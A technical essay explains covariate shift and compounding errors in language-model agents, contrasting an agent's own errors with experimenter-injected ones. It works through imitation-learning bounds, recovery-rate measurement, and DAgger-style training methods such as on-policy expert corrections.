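# Covariate shift, exposure bias and the difference between an agent's own errors and injected ones

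## Agents, histories and three distributions of states

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, while the right answer for each input stays the same. A program that acts in many steps can cause this shift itself, because its earlier actions partly determine its later inputs. After one wrong action, it may face a situation that its training data did not cover. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from demonstrations, have long studied this problem. Researchers in text generation call a closely related problem exposure bias, in which a model trains on correct text but then has to continue text it generated itself.

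AI agents built on language models have the same problem. They may work for dozens of turns, their errors can compound, and much of their usefulness depends on whether they recover. Researchers often test recovery by inserting an error into an agent's history and observing what it does next. This method assumes that an inserted error puts the agent in the same kind of situation as an error it makes itself.

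### The agent loop and its history

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for a coding agent. The agent puts the user's request into a prompt, and the model generates a response. If the response calls a tool, the agent observes the result and repeats the process until it has something to return.

Suppose a user complains that a billing program prints every date one day early. The bug is in `timezone.py`, which converts times. The agent searches the code, reads two files and then edits `invoice.py`, which only prints the date. This mistake is realistic. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) give localising a bug to the wrong file as an example of a coding agent's mistake. The agent must now choose its next action based on a record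 that contains its reasons for the edit, the edit and the tool's confirmation.

A second run is the same except that the agent never chose `invoice.py`. An experimenter stopped the run just before the edit, wrote the edit into the record as though the agent had made it, and let the agent continue. A careful experimenter also changes the file on disk so that the record and the code agree. Someone comparing the two records may not be able to tell which one contains the injected edit.

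The record is the agent's history: everything the model reads before it acts. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the history at turn t as

sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, each a is an action (the model's reasoning and its tool call) and each o is the environment's reply. They use this history as the agent's state, which departs from older usage in a way that matters later. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define a state as a minimal set of variables that, with the inputs still to come, fixes a system's future however the system got there. For a simple robot that may be a position and a velocity. A history keeps the whole route. Two agents can have identical files on disk and still be in different states, because one of them wrote a confident paragraph about `invoice.py`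 and the other wrote nothing.

The files also matter, though the agent sees them only through its tools. Lauffer and colleagues point out that covariate shift can arise both in the environment and in the agent's own earlier tokens.

### Policies and the states they reach

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action after a given history. Here the policy is a language model together with anything else that affects those probabilities, such as the system prompt and the sampling temperature.

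A policy and an environment together determine how often each history occurs. Li and colleagues' set-up has the policy and the environment take turns, so the probability of a history is a product:

P(sₜ) = P(x) · π(a₁ | s₁) · Env(o₁ | s₁, a₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) · Env(oₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The factors marked π come from the agent, and those marked Env come from its environment. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) defines the state distribution at step t as the distribution of states after the policy has acted at every earlier step. Averaging these distributions over the T steps of a task gives d_π, the policy's state distribution.

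A history is on-policy for π when π chose every action in it. An injected edit breaks this at step k, where the experimenter's procedure chooses the action, so that step's factor in the product no longer comes from π.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert policy, which may be a person, a script or a stronger language model, supplies demonstrations, and a learner policy trains on them by supervised learning. Training lowers the loss −log π_learner(a | s), which is small when the learner gives the expert's action a high probability. The loss is averaged over the demonstrations, which contain only the histories s that the expert reached and the actions a that it took there.

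Ross and colleagues contrast this with the quantity that ought to be small, the learner's loss averaged over the histories that the learner itself reaches. Nobody can calculate that average from the demonstrations, because you have to run the learner to find out which histories it reaches.

The mismatch between those two averages is covariate shift as it appears in behaviour cloning. The right action after a wrong edit to `invoice.py` is still what the expert would do, which is to undo the edit and look at the time-zone code. But if the expert never edits the wrong file, no demonstration contains that repair. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several reasons why a learner strays from the expert's path. The network may be too small to copy the expert fully, the demonstrations cover only some variations of the task, the environment may respond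 differently to the same action, and demonstrators make mistakes. Those mistakes can also help the learner, since an expert who sometimes opens the wrong file and backs out of it supplies examples of recovery. The expert's histories may therefore contain errors, but only the kinds the expert makes and as often as the expert makes them.

### Training, use and testing

Any argument about recovery involves three distributions of states. The expert's distribution, d_expert, contains the situations used for training. The learner's distribution, d_learner, contains the situations that arise in use. The test distribution, d_test, contains the situations an experimenter constructs to measure something. In the running example, d_expert has many histories in which someone goes straight to `timezone.py`, and d_learner has some in which the agent strays into `invoice.py` on its own. The experimenter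 chooses how many wrong edits d_test contains and which files they are in.

This picture applies most clearly to a model trained by behaviour cloning alone. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and Li and colleagues class that as training on the learner's own state distribution. The training distribution for many current agents is therefore a mixture, and the gap between training and use may be narrower than with behaviour cloning alone. This does not narrow the gap between use and testing, because the experimenter sets d_test regardless of how the agent was trained.

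The experimenter chooses which tasks to use, who produces the steps before the error, what the error is, how to word it, and how far the run continues before the agent takes over. *ParaRecover (2026)*, a benchmark for agents that call several tools in parallel, uses hand-selected real runs that contain errors and also injects errors of 14 predefined types into correct runs. For its harder level, it also injects further errors into runs that have already gone wrong. A single recovery score from such a benchmark averages over situations with quite different origins.

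### What "off-policy" leaves out

Off-policy means produced by something other than the policy under study, so its meaning depends on which policy that is. Li et al. and Lauffer et al. study a learner and call the expert's demonstrations off-policy because the learner did not produce them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) study how a model processes text and call text off-policy when something other than that model wrote it. This includes a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn that the model did not generate.

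A researcher who reports results on "off-policy error states" might have studied either the agent's own errors or injected ones. When an agent chooses to edit `invoice.py` and so leaves the histories that the expert reaches, the resulting history is off-policy relative to the expert but on-policy relative to the agent. When an experimenter writes the edit, the history is off-policy relative to the agent and usually relative to the expert too.

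In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test how agents that operate a computer through its screen recover from policy-induced errors, meaning mistakes that come from an agent's own actions. They collected failed runs from 12 agents, had human experts find the step at which each run went wrong, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before that step. To test an agent, they replay the corrected steps, the wrong step and up to five steps after it, convert the record to the tested agent's format, and hand over control. Each error was originally made by an agent, but it is an injected error for any other agent that takes over.

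The same caution applies to *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, in which Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compare artificial errors with what they call on-policy errors. They sample the on-policy errors from a model trained only on clean solutions, then ask a sibling model, trained on solutions with injected errors, to continue from them. The two models share a base model and a task, so the errors are probably close to those the sibling would make, but they still come from a different policy.

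An own-error state is a history that contains a mistake the tested model made itself. An injected-error state is a history into which an experimenter has put a mistake attributed to the model. The model might have made the same mistake, in exactly the same words, on some other run. The two kinds differ in how the histories arise, and therefore in how often each history turns up, so a single record is seldom enough to tell them apart.

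### Errors of the agent and faults of the environment

Researchers also use "fault" and "error" for things that go wrong outside the agent. An environment fault is a failure such as a tool timing out or returning false data. In the running example, the search tool might return an out-of-date index that places the date conversion in `invoice.py`. *ParaRecover* includes errors both in the agent's planning and in what the tool returns. When Bu and colleagues compare benchmarks, they use separate labels for synthetic errors, environment disturbances, adversarial attacks and policy-induced errors.

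If an experimenter makes a tool time out during a live run, the situation may be rare, but the agent still chose every action in its history. If the experimenter writes a wrong edit into the agent's turn, the history shows the agent making a choice it did not make. Good recovery from timeouts is therefore weak evidence about recovery from wrong edits, even when both tests are called fault injection.

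It is not always clear whether an error is the agent's own. An agent that trusts the out-of-date index and edits `invoice.py` has done what a competent programmer might do with the same information. It seems reasonable to trace the problem to the first thing that went wrong, which here is the index. If the tests then fail and the agent keeps refining `invoice.py`, it has made a new error of its own.

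### Recovery rate, and what a test of it can tell

The recovery rate is the share of error states from which the agent gets back on track, under a stated criterion and step limit. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) study errors that arise naturally in agents' runs. They calculate the rate as R / (R + N), where R is the number of errors from which the agent recovered and N is the number from which it did not. For each error, they specify an observable condition that would show that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. They count the agent as recovered from the first step that meets this condition.

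One of their examples is a flight search. At step 3 the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. This counts as a recovery if the limit is ten steps after the error, but as a failure if the limit is three, even though the agent noticed its mistake almost at once.

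Criteria for recovery differ as much as limits do. Duan and colleagues ask whether the agent resolved the local error, and they count a recovery even if the agent never acknowledged the error. Bu and colleagues ask whether the agent completed the whole task, and they record separately whether it recognised the error right after taking over. An agent that restores `invoice.py` but never finds the bug meets the first criterion but not the second. An agent that fixes `timezone.py` but leaves a harmless stray edit behind might meet only the second. Two recovery rates are comparable only if they use the same criterion and the same limit.

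Suppose they do match. Let r(s) be the probability that the agent, continuing from history s, recovers within the limit. The recovery rate in use is the average of r(s) over the agent's own-error states, which are the part of d_learner that contains its mistakes. The recovery rate in an injection test is the average of the same r(s) over the injected-error states in d_test. The difference between them is

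Σ [P_own(s) − P_injected(s)] · r(s)

summed over all histories, where P_own and P_injected are the probabilities of s within each set of error states.

The difference can be large. Suppose the agent recovers 90 percent of the time after wrongly editing a file unrelated to dates, and 30 percent of the time after wrongly editing `invoice.py`, where the edit looks plausible. If nine in ten of its own wrong edits are of the plausible kind, its recovery rate in use is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36 percent. An experimenter who picks wrong files at random gets mostly unrelated ones. If the proportions reverse, the measured rate is 84 percent for the same agent under the same criterion. An experimenter who injected only errors harder to recover from than the agent's own would underestimate the recovery rate.

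The formula gives two easy cases in which recovery measured on error states an experimenter constructs tells us about recovery on those the learner reaches. Either the two sets of states have the same distribution, or r(s) hardly varies over the histories where the two distributions differ. Otherwise, we need to know how the distributions differ and how r(s) varies with those differences. Matching the types of mistake may not be enough, because r(s) depends on the whole history, including the task, the reasoning that led up to the edit, and the words the agent or someone else used to explain it.

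## How small errors compound over a long task

Suppose a learner disagrees with its expert on one step in a thousand, measured on the expert's histories, and a task takes 100 steps. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 wrong steps per task, but this can be an underestimate because the learner may no longer be on one of the expert's histories after a mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on a behaviour-cloned learner's losses therefore grows with the square of the task's length.

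### The quadratic bound

Let e be the learner's error rate on the expert's histories, averaged over the T steps of a task. Each step costs something between 0 and 1, and J is a policy's expected total cost. The bound is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

To see why, take an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. Let eᵢ be the probability that the learner would disagree with it at step i of the expert's run. These probabilities average e, so they add up to Te. Now let the learner act alone. Until its first mistake it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still on one of the expert's histories, and the probability that the first mistake comes at step i is at most eᵢ. Nothing in the demonstrations tells us how the learner behaves after that. The safe assumption is that it pays the full cost of 1 at step i and at every later step, which makes T − i + 1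 steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

Σ eᵢ · (T − i + 1) ≤ T · Σ eᵢ = T · Te = T²e

One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a first mistake can spoil.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 lost steps, a hundred times the naive figure of 0.1. A learner that is equally likely to err at every step and never recovers loses about 4.9 steps on average. About one run in ten contains a mistake, and in those runs about half the steps are lost on average.

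The full 10 is possible if the mistakes come early. *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with a start, a good situation and a bad one. The expert passes through the start once and spends the other T − 1 steps in the good situation. The learner errs at the start with probability eT, here 10 percent, and never errs in the good situation, so its error rate over the expert's 100 steps is 0.001. But an error at the start puts it in the bad situation, where it always chooses the wrong action, so it errs on all 100 steps. Its expected number of errors is therefore 0.1 × 100 = 10. Checking the learner against more demonstrations would not reveal that it is always wrong in the bad situation, because the expert never goes there. For the agent fixing the billing program, the start might be the choice of which file to edit.

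*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no training algorithm can beat the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert during training. The worst case has to include mistakes that would do a lot of damage even for the expert, since a better bound exists when the expert would lose little from them.

### When the expert can repair the damage

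Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. An expert can undo a wrong edit to `invoice.py` in two or three steps, so u is about 3 for that mistake. If the agent has already emailed wrong invoices to customers, the expert cannot get them back, and u may be as large as the number of steps remaining.

The proof of the better bound uses runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the learner does. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's, and then it adds at most u. Summing over all T handovers gives

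J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uT · e_own

where e_own is the learner's error rate averaged over the histories that the learner itself reaches. With u = 3, T = 100 and e_own = 0.001, the expected loss is at most 0.3 steps.

Easy repairs alone do not make behaviour cloning safe, because we can only measure e from the demonstrations, and e_own can be far larger. In Sokolov's example, suppose the loss counts disagreements with the expert. Then u is at most 1, because an expert who takes over never disagrees with itself. But a tenth of the learner's runs are wrong at every step, so e_own is 0.1 rather than 0.001, and the bound is again 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10. The loss grows linearly only if the learner also has a low error rate on its own histories. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues introduced, tries to achieve this.

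Researchers call a task recoverable when u is small. This expert recoverability is a property of the task and the expert, while the recovery rate is a property of the learner. An agent may never recover even though a single undo command would have fixed its error at any step of the run. Another agent may fail to recover from the invoice emails because nobody could. A low recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked whether a competent policy could have recovered from the same error states.

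For coding agents, u is probably small most of the time, because version control makes most edits easy to reverse. This assumption is much less safe for agents that send messages, spend money or delete data.

### The chance of a perfect run

A simpler argument, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that if a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all t steps of a task right with probability pᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. At p = 0.999, the model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, and at p = 0.99, about 37 percent of the time.

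Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the task length at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, this horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and 6,931 at p = 0.9999. The formula LeCun uses to argue that long generations fail also implies that halving the error rate doubles the horizon when p is close to 1. Two models with step accuracies of 99.9 and 99.95 percent score almost the same on a short test, but the second can handle tasks twice as long.

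The formula pᵗ rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state explicitly: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. The quadratic bound also relies on the second, pessimistic assumption, but it counts spoiled steps rather than spoiled tasks.

The same researchers then tested the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and asked them to keep a running total as one word arrived per turn. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. When it answered without reasoning first, the best model, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below one half within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5 percent to produce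 that result, but the model started higher. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, partly because the history grew longer and partly because it contained errors.

The second assumption also fails, but its failure can make the formula underestimate an agent's chance of success. The agent in Duan and colleagues' flight search corrected its own mistake. For such an agent, pᵗ is the chance of a flawless run, which may be much lower than the chance of finishing the task. The formula may therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of success, depending on how quickly an agent's accuracy declines and how often it recovers.

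### Adding recovery

A slightly richer model has two states, on track and off track. At each step an agent on track leaves it with probability e, and an agent off track returns with probability r. (This r is a chance per step, unlike the earlier r(s), which was the chance of recovering within a whole step limit.) If q is the probability of being off track now, the probability at the next step is

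q_next = (1 − q) · e + q · (1 − r)

The first term covers agents that have just left the track, and the second covers those that were off it and stayed off. Over a long run q settles at the value where these flows balance, with q · r = (1 − q) · e, and so

q = e / (e + r)

For an agent that starts on track and errs on 1 percent of its steps, the model gives these figures:

| Chance of return per step (r) | Long-run share of steps off track | Expected steps off track in 100 | Expected steps off track in 1,000 |
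|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.9 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 14 | 164 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 29 | 476 |
| 0 | 100% | 37 | 901 |

The error rate is the same in every row. An agent that usually recovers within a couple of steps loses about 2 percent of a task of any length, while one that never recovers loses over a third of a 100-step task and nine tenths of a 1,000-step task. With any fixed r above zero, the loss eventually grows in proportion to T. It grows quadratically only when the task is short compared with the time the agent needs to recover.

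The row where r equals e is a version of an older example by Matti Kääriäinen, which Sokolov works through. A classifier labels a sequence in which every correct label is the same, and it predicts each label mostly by copying the previous one. It fails to copy with probability e, so one slip makes all later labels wrong until a second slip corrects them. At e = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of wrong labels is about 4.7, nearly as many as if the classifier never recovered.

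The model's estimate of how often the agent is off track also depends heavily on measuring recovery correctly. The chance of returning within k steps is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, so r = 0.05 gives a recovery rate of 40 percent within ten steps. In the earlier example of wrong edits, the true recovery rate was 36 percent, but the rate measured by the injection test was 84 percent. If both rates used a ten-step limit, r would be about 0.044 and 0.17 respectively. With e = 0.01, the agent would then be off track 19 percent of the time, but the estimate based on the injection test would be 6 percent.

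A single r is still a simplification, because some mistakes are much harder to escape than others. Suppose half of an agent's errors last two steps and the other half last 38. The average is 20 steps, as it is for r = 0.05, and the agent again spends 17 percent of its time off track. But the longer errors account for 95 percent of that time, so a test set that happened to leave them out would miss almost all of it.

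### When a longer task need not mean more mistakes

All of this takes the error rate e as given. Foster and colleagues asked in 2024 what error rate the learner should end up with, given a certain number of demonstrations, and found that under some conditions the length of the task drops out. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner can represent, and suppose the expert's policy is one of them. Train the learner with log loss, the −log π(a | s) of ordinary language-model training, on n complete and independent demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

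D² ≤ 2 · ln(|Π| / δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are over whole runs, one for the learner and one for the expert. If we score the quality of a run from 0 to 1, the learner's average score is at most D below the expert's. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, that is a loss of at most 6 percentage points, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. (Neural networks can represent infinitely many policies, and a measure of their complexity then replaces the count.)

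Minimising the log loss summed over steps picks the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so the logarithm of that product is a sum. The environment's terms in the sum are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect which one is picked.

The result is consistent with the quadratic bound. That bound multiplies the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run, which is at most Te, by the T steps that the mistake may affect. The chance grows with T if e is fixed. But if the number of demonstrations is fixed instead, e can fall as T rises, because longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. One mistake may still ruin the whole task, so the loss measured in steps can grow linearly with T, but not quadratically.

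However, the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery. It covers a learner that does well by rarely leaving the expert's histories, and such a learner could behave in any way once it has left them. A model that satisfies every condition might still do very badly in an injection test, because the experimenter puts it in situations its training didn't cover.

Some of the conditions suit language-model agents well. Developers train them with log loss, and the same network handles every step, which keeps Π from growing with the length of the task. The condition that the learner can represent the expert is doubtful. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that it may fail because a model of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet, a small student has to copy a stronger teacher, or the expert knows things that the learner cannot see. For example, an engineer who fixed a similar bug last year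 goes straight to `timezone.py`, but an agent that sees only the bug report cannot reliably reproduce that choice.

When the condition fails, the length of the task matters again. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log-loss training can then produce a policy whose squared distance from the expert is larger than that of the best available policy by a factor proportional to T. One cause is that log loss penalizes very small probabilities severely. If an otherwise excellent policy gives zero probability to an action the expert takes once in a million steps, its loss on that step is infinite, so training will select a worse policy that gives the action some probability.

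They also show that changing the loss function has limited benefit, because any method that adds up separate losses for each step can suffer the same proportional growth. An estimator that compares policies on whole runs avoids this growth but takes too much computation to be practical. I don't think this proves that real agents' errors grow by the full factor of T. The example behind the general barrier uses separate parameters for each step, unlike a language model, and its best policy is a squared distance of only 2^−T from perfect.

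That makes it an almost perfect copy of the expert, and the barrier theorem does not settle what happens when the best available policy is noticeably worse. None of these results covers reinforcement learning, which many agents also go through.

### Actions on a continuous scale

Errors can compound much faster in robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems whose actions are real numbers, such as the angle of a steering wheel. In the tasks it constructs, the expert is smooth and predictable, and the system settles down by itself when left alone. Even so, any learner restricted to similarly simple policies can have an error that grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. If the system is unstable without control, the error can grow exponentially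 for every method that learns from demonstrations alone.

The bounds for discrete actions do not carry over to continuous ones, because they depend on how often the learner matches the expert exactly. A learner that always comes very close to the right steering angle but never matches it has an error rate of 100 percent by that measure. The learner also does not know how the system responds to its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues build pairs of systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections, so that a policy suited to one makes the other unstable. In their simulation, ordinary behaviour cloning ended up further off course than a controller that did nothing.

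Most language-model agents choose from a finite set of tokens, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. A click two pixels from the centre of a button usually has the same effect as one at the centre. The theorem matters more for a model that steers a robot, where small deviations affect the robot's next position.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two common practices can prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the system is stable by itself, the learner can commit to several actions at a time, which gives small errors fewer chances to feed back into its decisions. If it isn't, the people collecting the demonstrations can add noise to the expert's actions, which pushes the expert slightly off course so that the demonstrations include its corrections. The proof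 requires an expert that can recover from small disturbances, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

### How much of the learner's ground the expert covers

Discrete tasks also become easier when the expert visits the situations in which the learner will need help. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, measure this with a number C, the largest ratio between how often the learner reaches a state and how often the expert does. If C is 5, the learner reaches no state more than five times as often as the expert, and its error rate on its own states is at most five times its error rate on the expert's. Putting this into the linear bound gives an extra cost of at most

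min(TCue, T²e)

With T = 100, C = 5, u = 3 and e = 0.001, the bound is 1.5 lost steps, compared with 10 for the quadratic bound. If C is 100, the first term rises to 30, and the quadratic bound is tighter.

Spencer and colleagues use this to divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert, and enough data drives e to zero. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert and reaches states the expert never does, so C is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains. The third, which they call the Goldilocks regime, lies between these two. The learner is imperfect, but C is finite. They found that popular imitation learning benchmarks were in the easy regime and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them, so good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence that compounding is harmless elsewhere.

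Their example of the harder regimes is a self-driving car. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a learner can predict the demonstrations well by repeating the previous action. When the learner brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it has just braked. In the two-state model, this car has a low e on the expert's states and an r close to zero. A language-model agent also has its previous actions in its context at every step, so it could learn the same habit.

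It is difficult to say which regime a language-model agent is in, because its state is its whole history, and two long histories almost never match word for word. If the expert is also a language model, it may give every possible text some tiny probability, which makes C finite but too large for the bound to be useful. In practice, it matters more whether the demonstrations contain histories similar enough for the agent to generalise from. An agent that has seen experts undo wrong edits in other projects may know what to do about `invoice.py`, even though no expert made that particular mistake.

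## Training on the states the learner itself reaches

An expert's demonstrations don't show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed letting the learner make its own mistakes and asking the expert what it would do in the situations that follow. They named the algorithm DAgger, for dataset aggregation, and many later methods for language-model agents build on it.

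### The DAgger algorithm

1. Train a first learner on the expert's demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Let a mixture of expert and learner carry out the task. At each step the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the learner acts.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in every state the mixture visited, including those where the learner acted.
4. Add these pairs of state and expert action to the data from all earlier rounds.
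5. Train a new learner on the whole collection, lower β and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep whichever learner does best in validation.

The expert's answer in step 3 is only a label, so the learner's own action still goes ahead. If the learner edits `invoice.py` when the expert would open `timezone.py`, the expert's choice is recorded as the label, but the next history contains the wrong edit. The expert's label for that history is to undo the edit. The training data now include a repair that the expert never needed in its own runs. People who write artificial errors into demonstrations have to guess which mistakes to cover, but here the mistakes come from the learner's own runs.

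The expert's share β matters most in the early rounds, when a poor learner could fill the data with situations that later learners will never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, often works best.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Training on more of a human expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and did not teach the learner to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The behaviour-cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, and more demonstrations did not help. The player trained with DAgger kept reaching those places, collected the expert's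 labels there and learned to get out.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. In that task, the learner's earlier output affects only one input, the previous letter, so the learner has little opportunity to create unfamiliar situations.

### What the guarantee covers

DAgger's guarantee is about e_own, the learner's error rate on its own histories. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss of policy π on the states from round i, and let πᵢ be the learner that collected them, acting alone. After N rounds,

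(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε + γ

where ε is the lowest average loss that any single policy could achieve on the states from all rounds together. The regret, γ, limits how much worse the sequence of learners did than that policy. Researchers call a training procedure no-regret if γ falls to zero as N grows.

The left-hand side is the average of the learners' losses on their own states. At least one learner has a loss on its own states no higher than this average, and therefore at most ε + γ. Once γ is negligible, the linear bound limits the extra cost to about uTε, whereas the bound for behaviour cloning grows with T².

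Retraining on all the data keeps regret low. A learner whose training data already included the states it was about to visit would have no regret. The real learner has not yet trained on those states, but after many rounds one more batch hardly changes it, so it is nearly the same as the learner with no regret.

The proof requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, but a neural network's loss does not have that shape as a function of its weights. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, although 15 were enough for laps of about 1,000 steps. Finally, ε may not be small, because there may be no policy available to the learner that can imitate the expert across all the collected states. More rounds would not fix that.

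### When some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger's loss counts disagreements with the expert, regardless of their consequences. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert goes straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore have a low loss.

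Their algorithm AggreVaTe trains on costs instead. The learner acts until a random time and then tries one exploratory action. The expert finishes the task, and the algorithm records the total cost from the exploratory action onwards. The learner then trains to choose actions that lead to the lowest total cost when the expert finishes the task. Driving off the cliff gets a very high cost, while a wrong edit that the expert can undo in two steps gets a low one.

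These runs also provide evidence about expert recoverability, which is how much of the damage from a wrong action a competent policy could repair.

However, an action that would work out well for the expert may work out badly for the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. If the expert can drive the narrow road but no policy available to the learner can, AggreVaTe may still train the learner to take it, and the learner will eventually fall off. Similarly, a small coding agent might learn to start a large rewrite that only its teacher could finish.

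### Handing an agent's run to an expert

Plain DAgger is awkward for language-model agents. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a single expert action per state doesn't produce a finished run that unit tests can check. Asking the expert at every step also means reprocessing the history each time.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore have the student start a task and the expert finish it, and they call the resulting runs on-policy expert corrections. They pick the switching turn at random between 0 and 30, rewrite the history in the expert's format, and let the expert continue without telling it that another model wrote the earlier turns. They discard any run whose final patch fails the tests. When they train the student on the rest, they mask the student's own turns from the loss, so these turns serve as context but the student does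 not learn to reproduce them.

In one of their examples, the student spends 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert finds and fixes it. The expert's first turn responds to a history that came entirely from the student. Ten turns later, much of the history is the expert's work. The method therefore covers the student's states less directly than DAgger does, and Lauffer and colleagues say that it lacks the no-regret guarantee.

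Including corrected runs still worked better than training on demonstrations alone. Lauffer and colleagues' larger student has 32 billion parameters, and its expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the student solved 31.2 percent before this training and 36.0 percent after training on 3,000 more expert runs. With 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs instead, it solved 39.0 percent, so the gain did not come from a larger number of runs. The best mixture, 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs, reached 40.0 percent. For training sets of similar size, they report relative gains over behaviour cloning of 14 percent for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13 percent for the larger one.

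In a smaller comparison, the student solved 31.0 percent of the issues when the expert took over in turns 0 to 6 and 32.6 percent when it took over in turns 16 to 30. The difference is eight issues, too few to show that longer student prefixes are better.

### When the student's own successes hurt

Lauffer and colleagues tested whether the student also benefits from training on its own actions in successful runs. They let it finish tasks alone and trained it on the runs that passed the tests. The smaller student gained little or nothing, and the larger one became much worse. Removing the mask from the corrected runs had a similar effect, cutting the larger student's score from 40.0 to 31.8 percent and erasing almost all of the gain.

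A patch can pass the tests even if the agent behaved badly while producing it. On an easy task, an agent can read files in small pieces for dozens of turns and still succeed, and training on that run reinforces the habit. Lauffer and colleagues filtered out runs in which the agent took an identical action three times in a row or used a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. The filter removed under 4 percent of the larger student's runs, but without it that student's score fell to 36.4 percent.

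Training on the student's own successful runs did harm even after this filtering, so the runs probably contained other bad habits. This is evidence against imitating the student's successes, but reinforcement learning might not do the same damage, because it can also make the actions in failed runs less likely.

### Asking the teacher at every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's probability of being chosen shrinks during training. The teacher labels every turn, whoever acts. They also test a variant that takes only its order of play from AggreVaTe, with the student starting and the teacher finishing. The student still learns to copy the teacher's actions, with no measure of the loss each action leads to.

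They compare both with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the whole run and the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses the reverse KL divergence as the grade. For each token that the student generates, the penalty is

log π_student(token | history) − log π_teacher(token | history)

and training lowers its average. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher would have given it 0.3, the penalty is log 3, or about 1.1. The student gets detailed feedback in situations it reached by itself, whereas reinforcement learning may only tell it whether the whole run succeeded.

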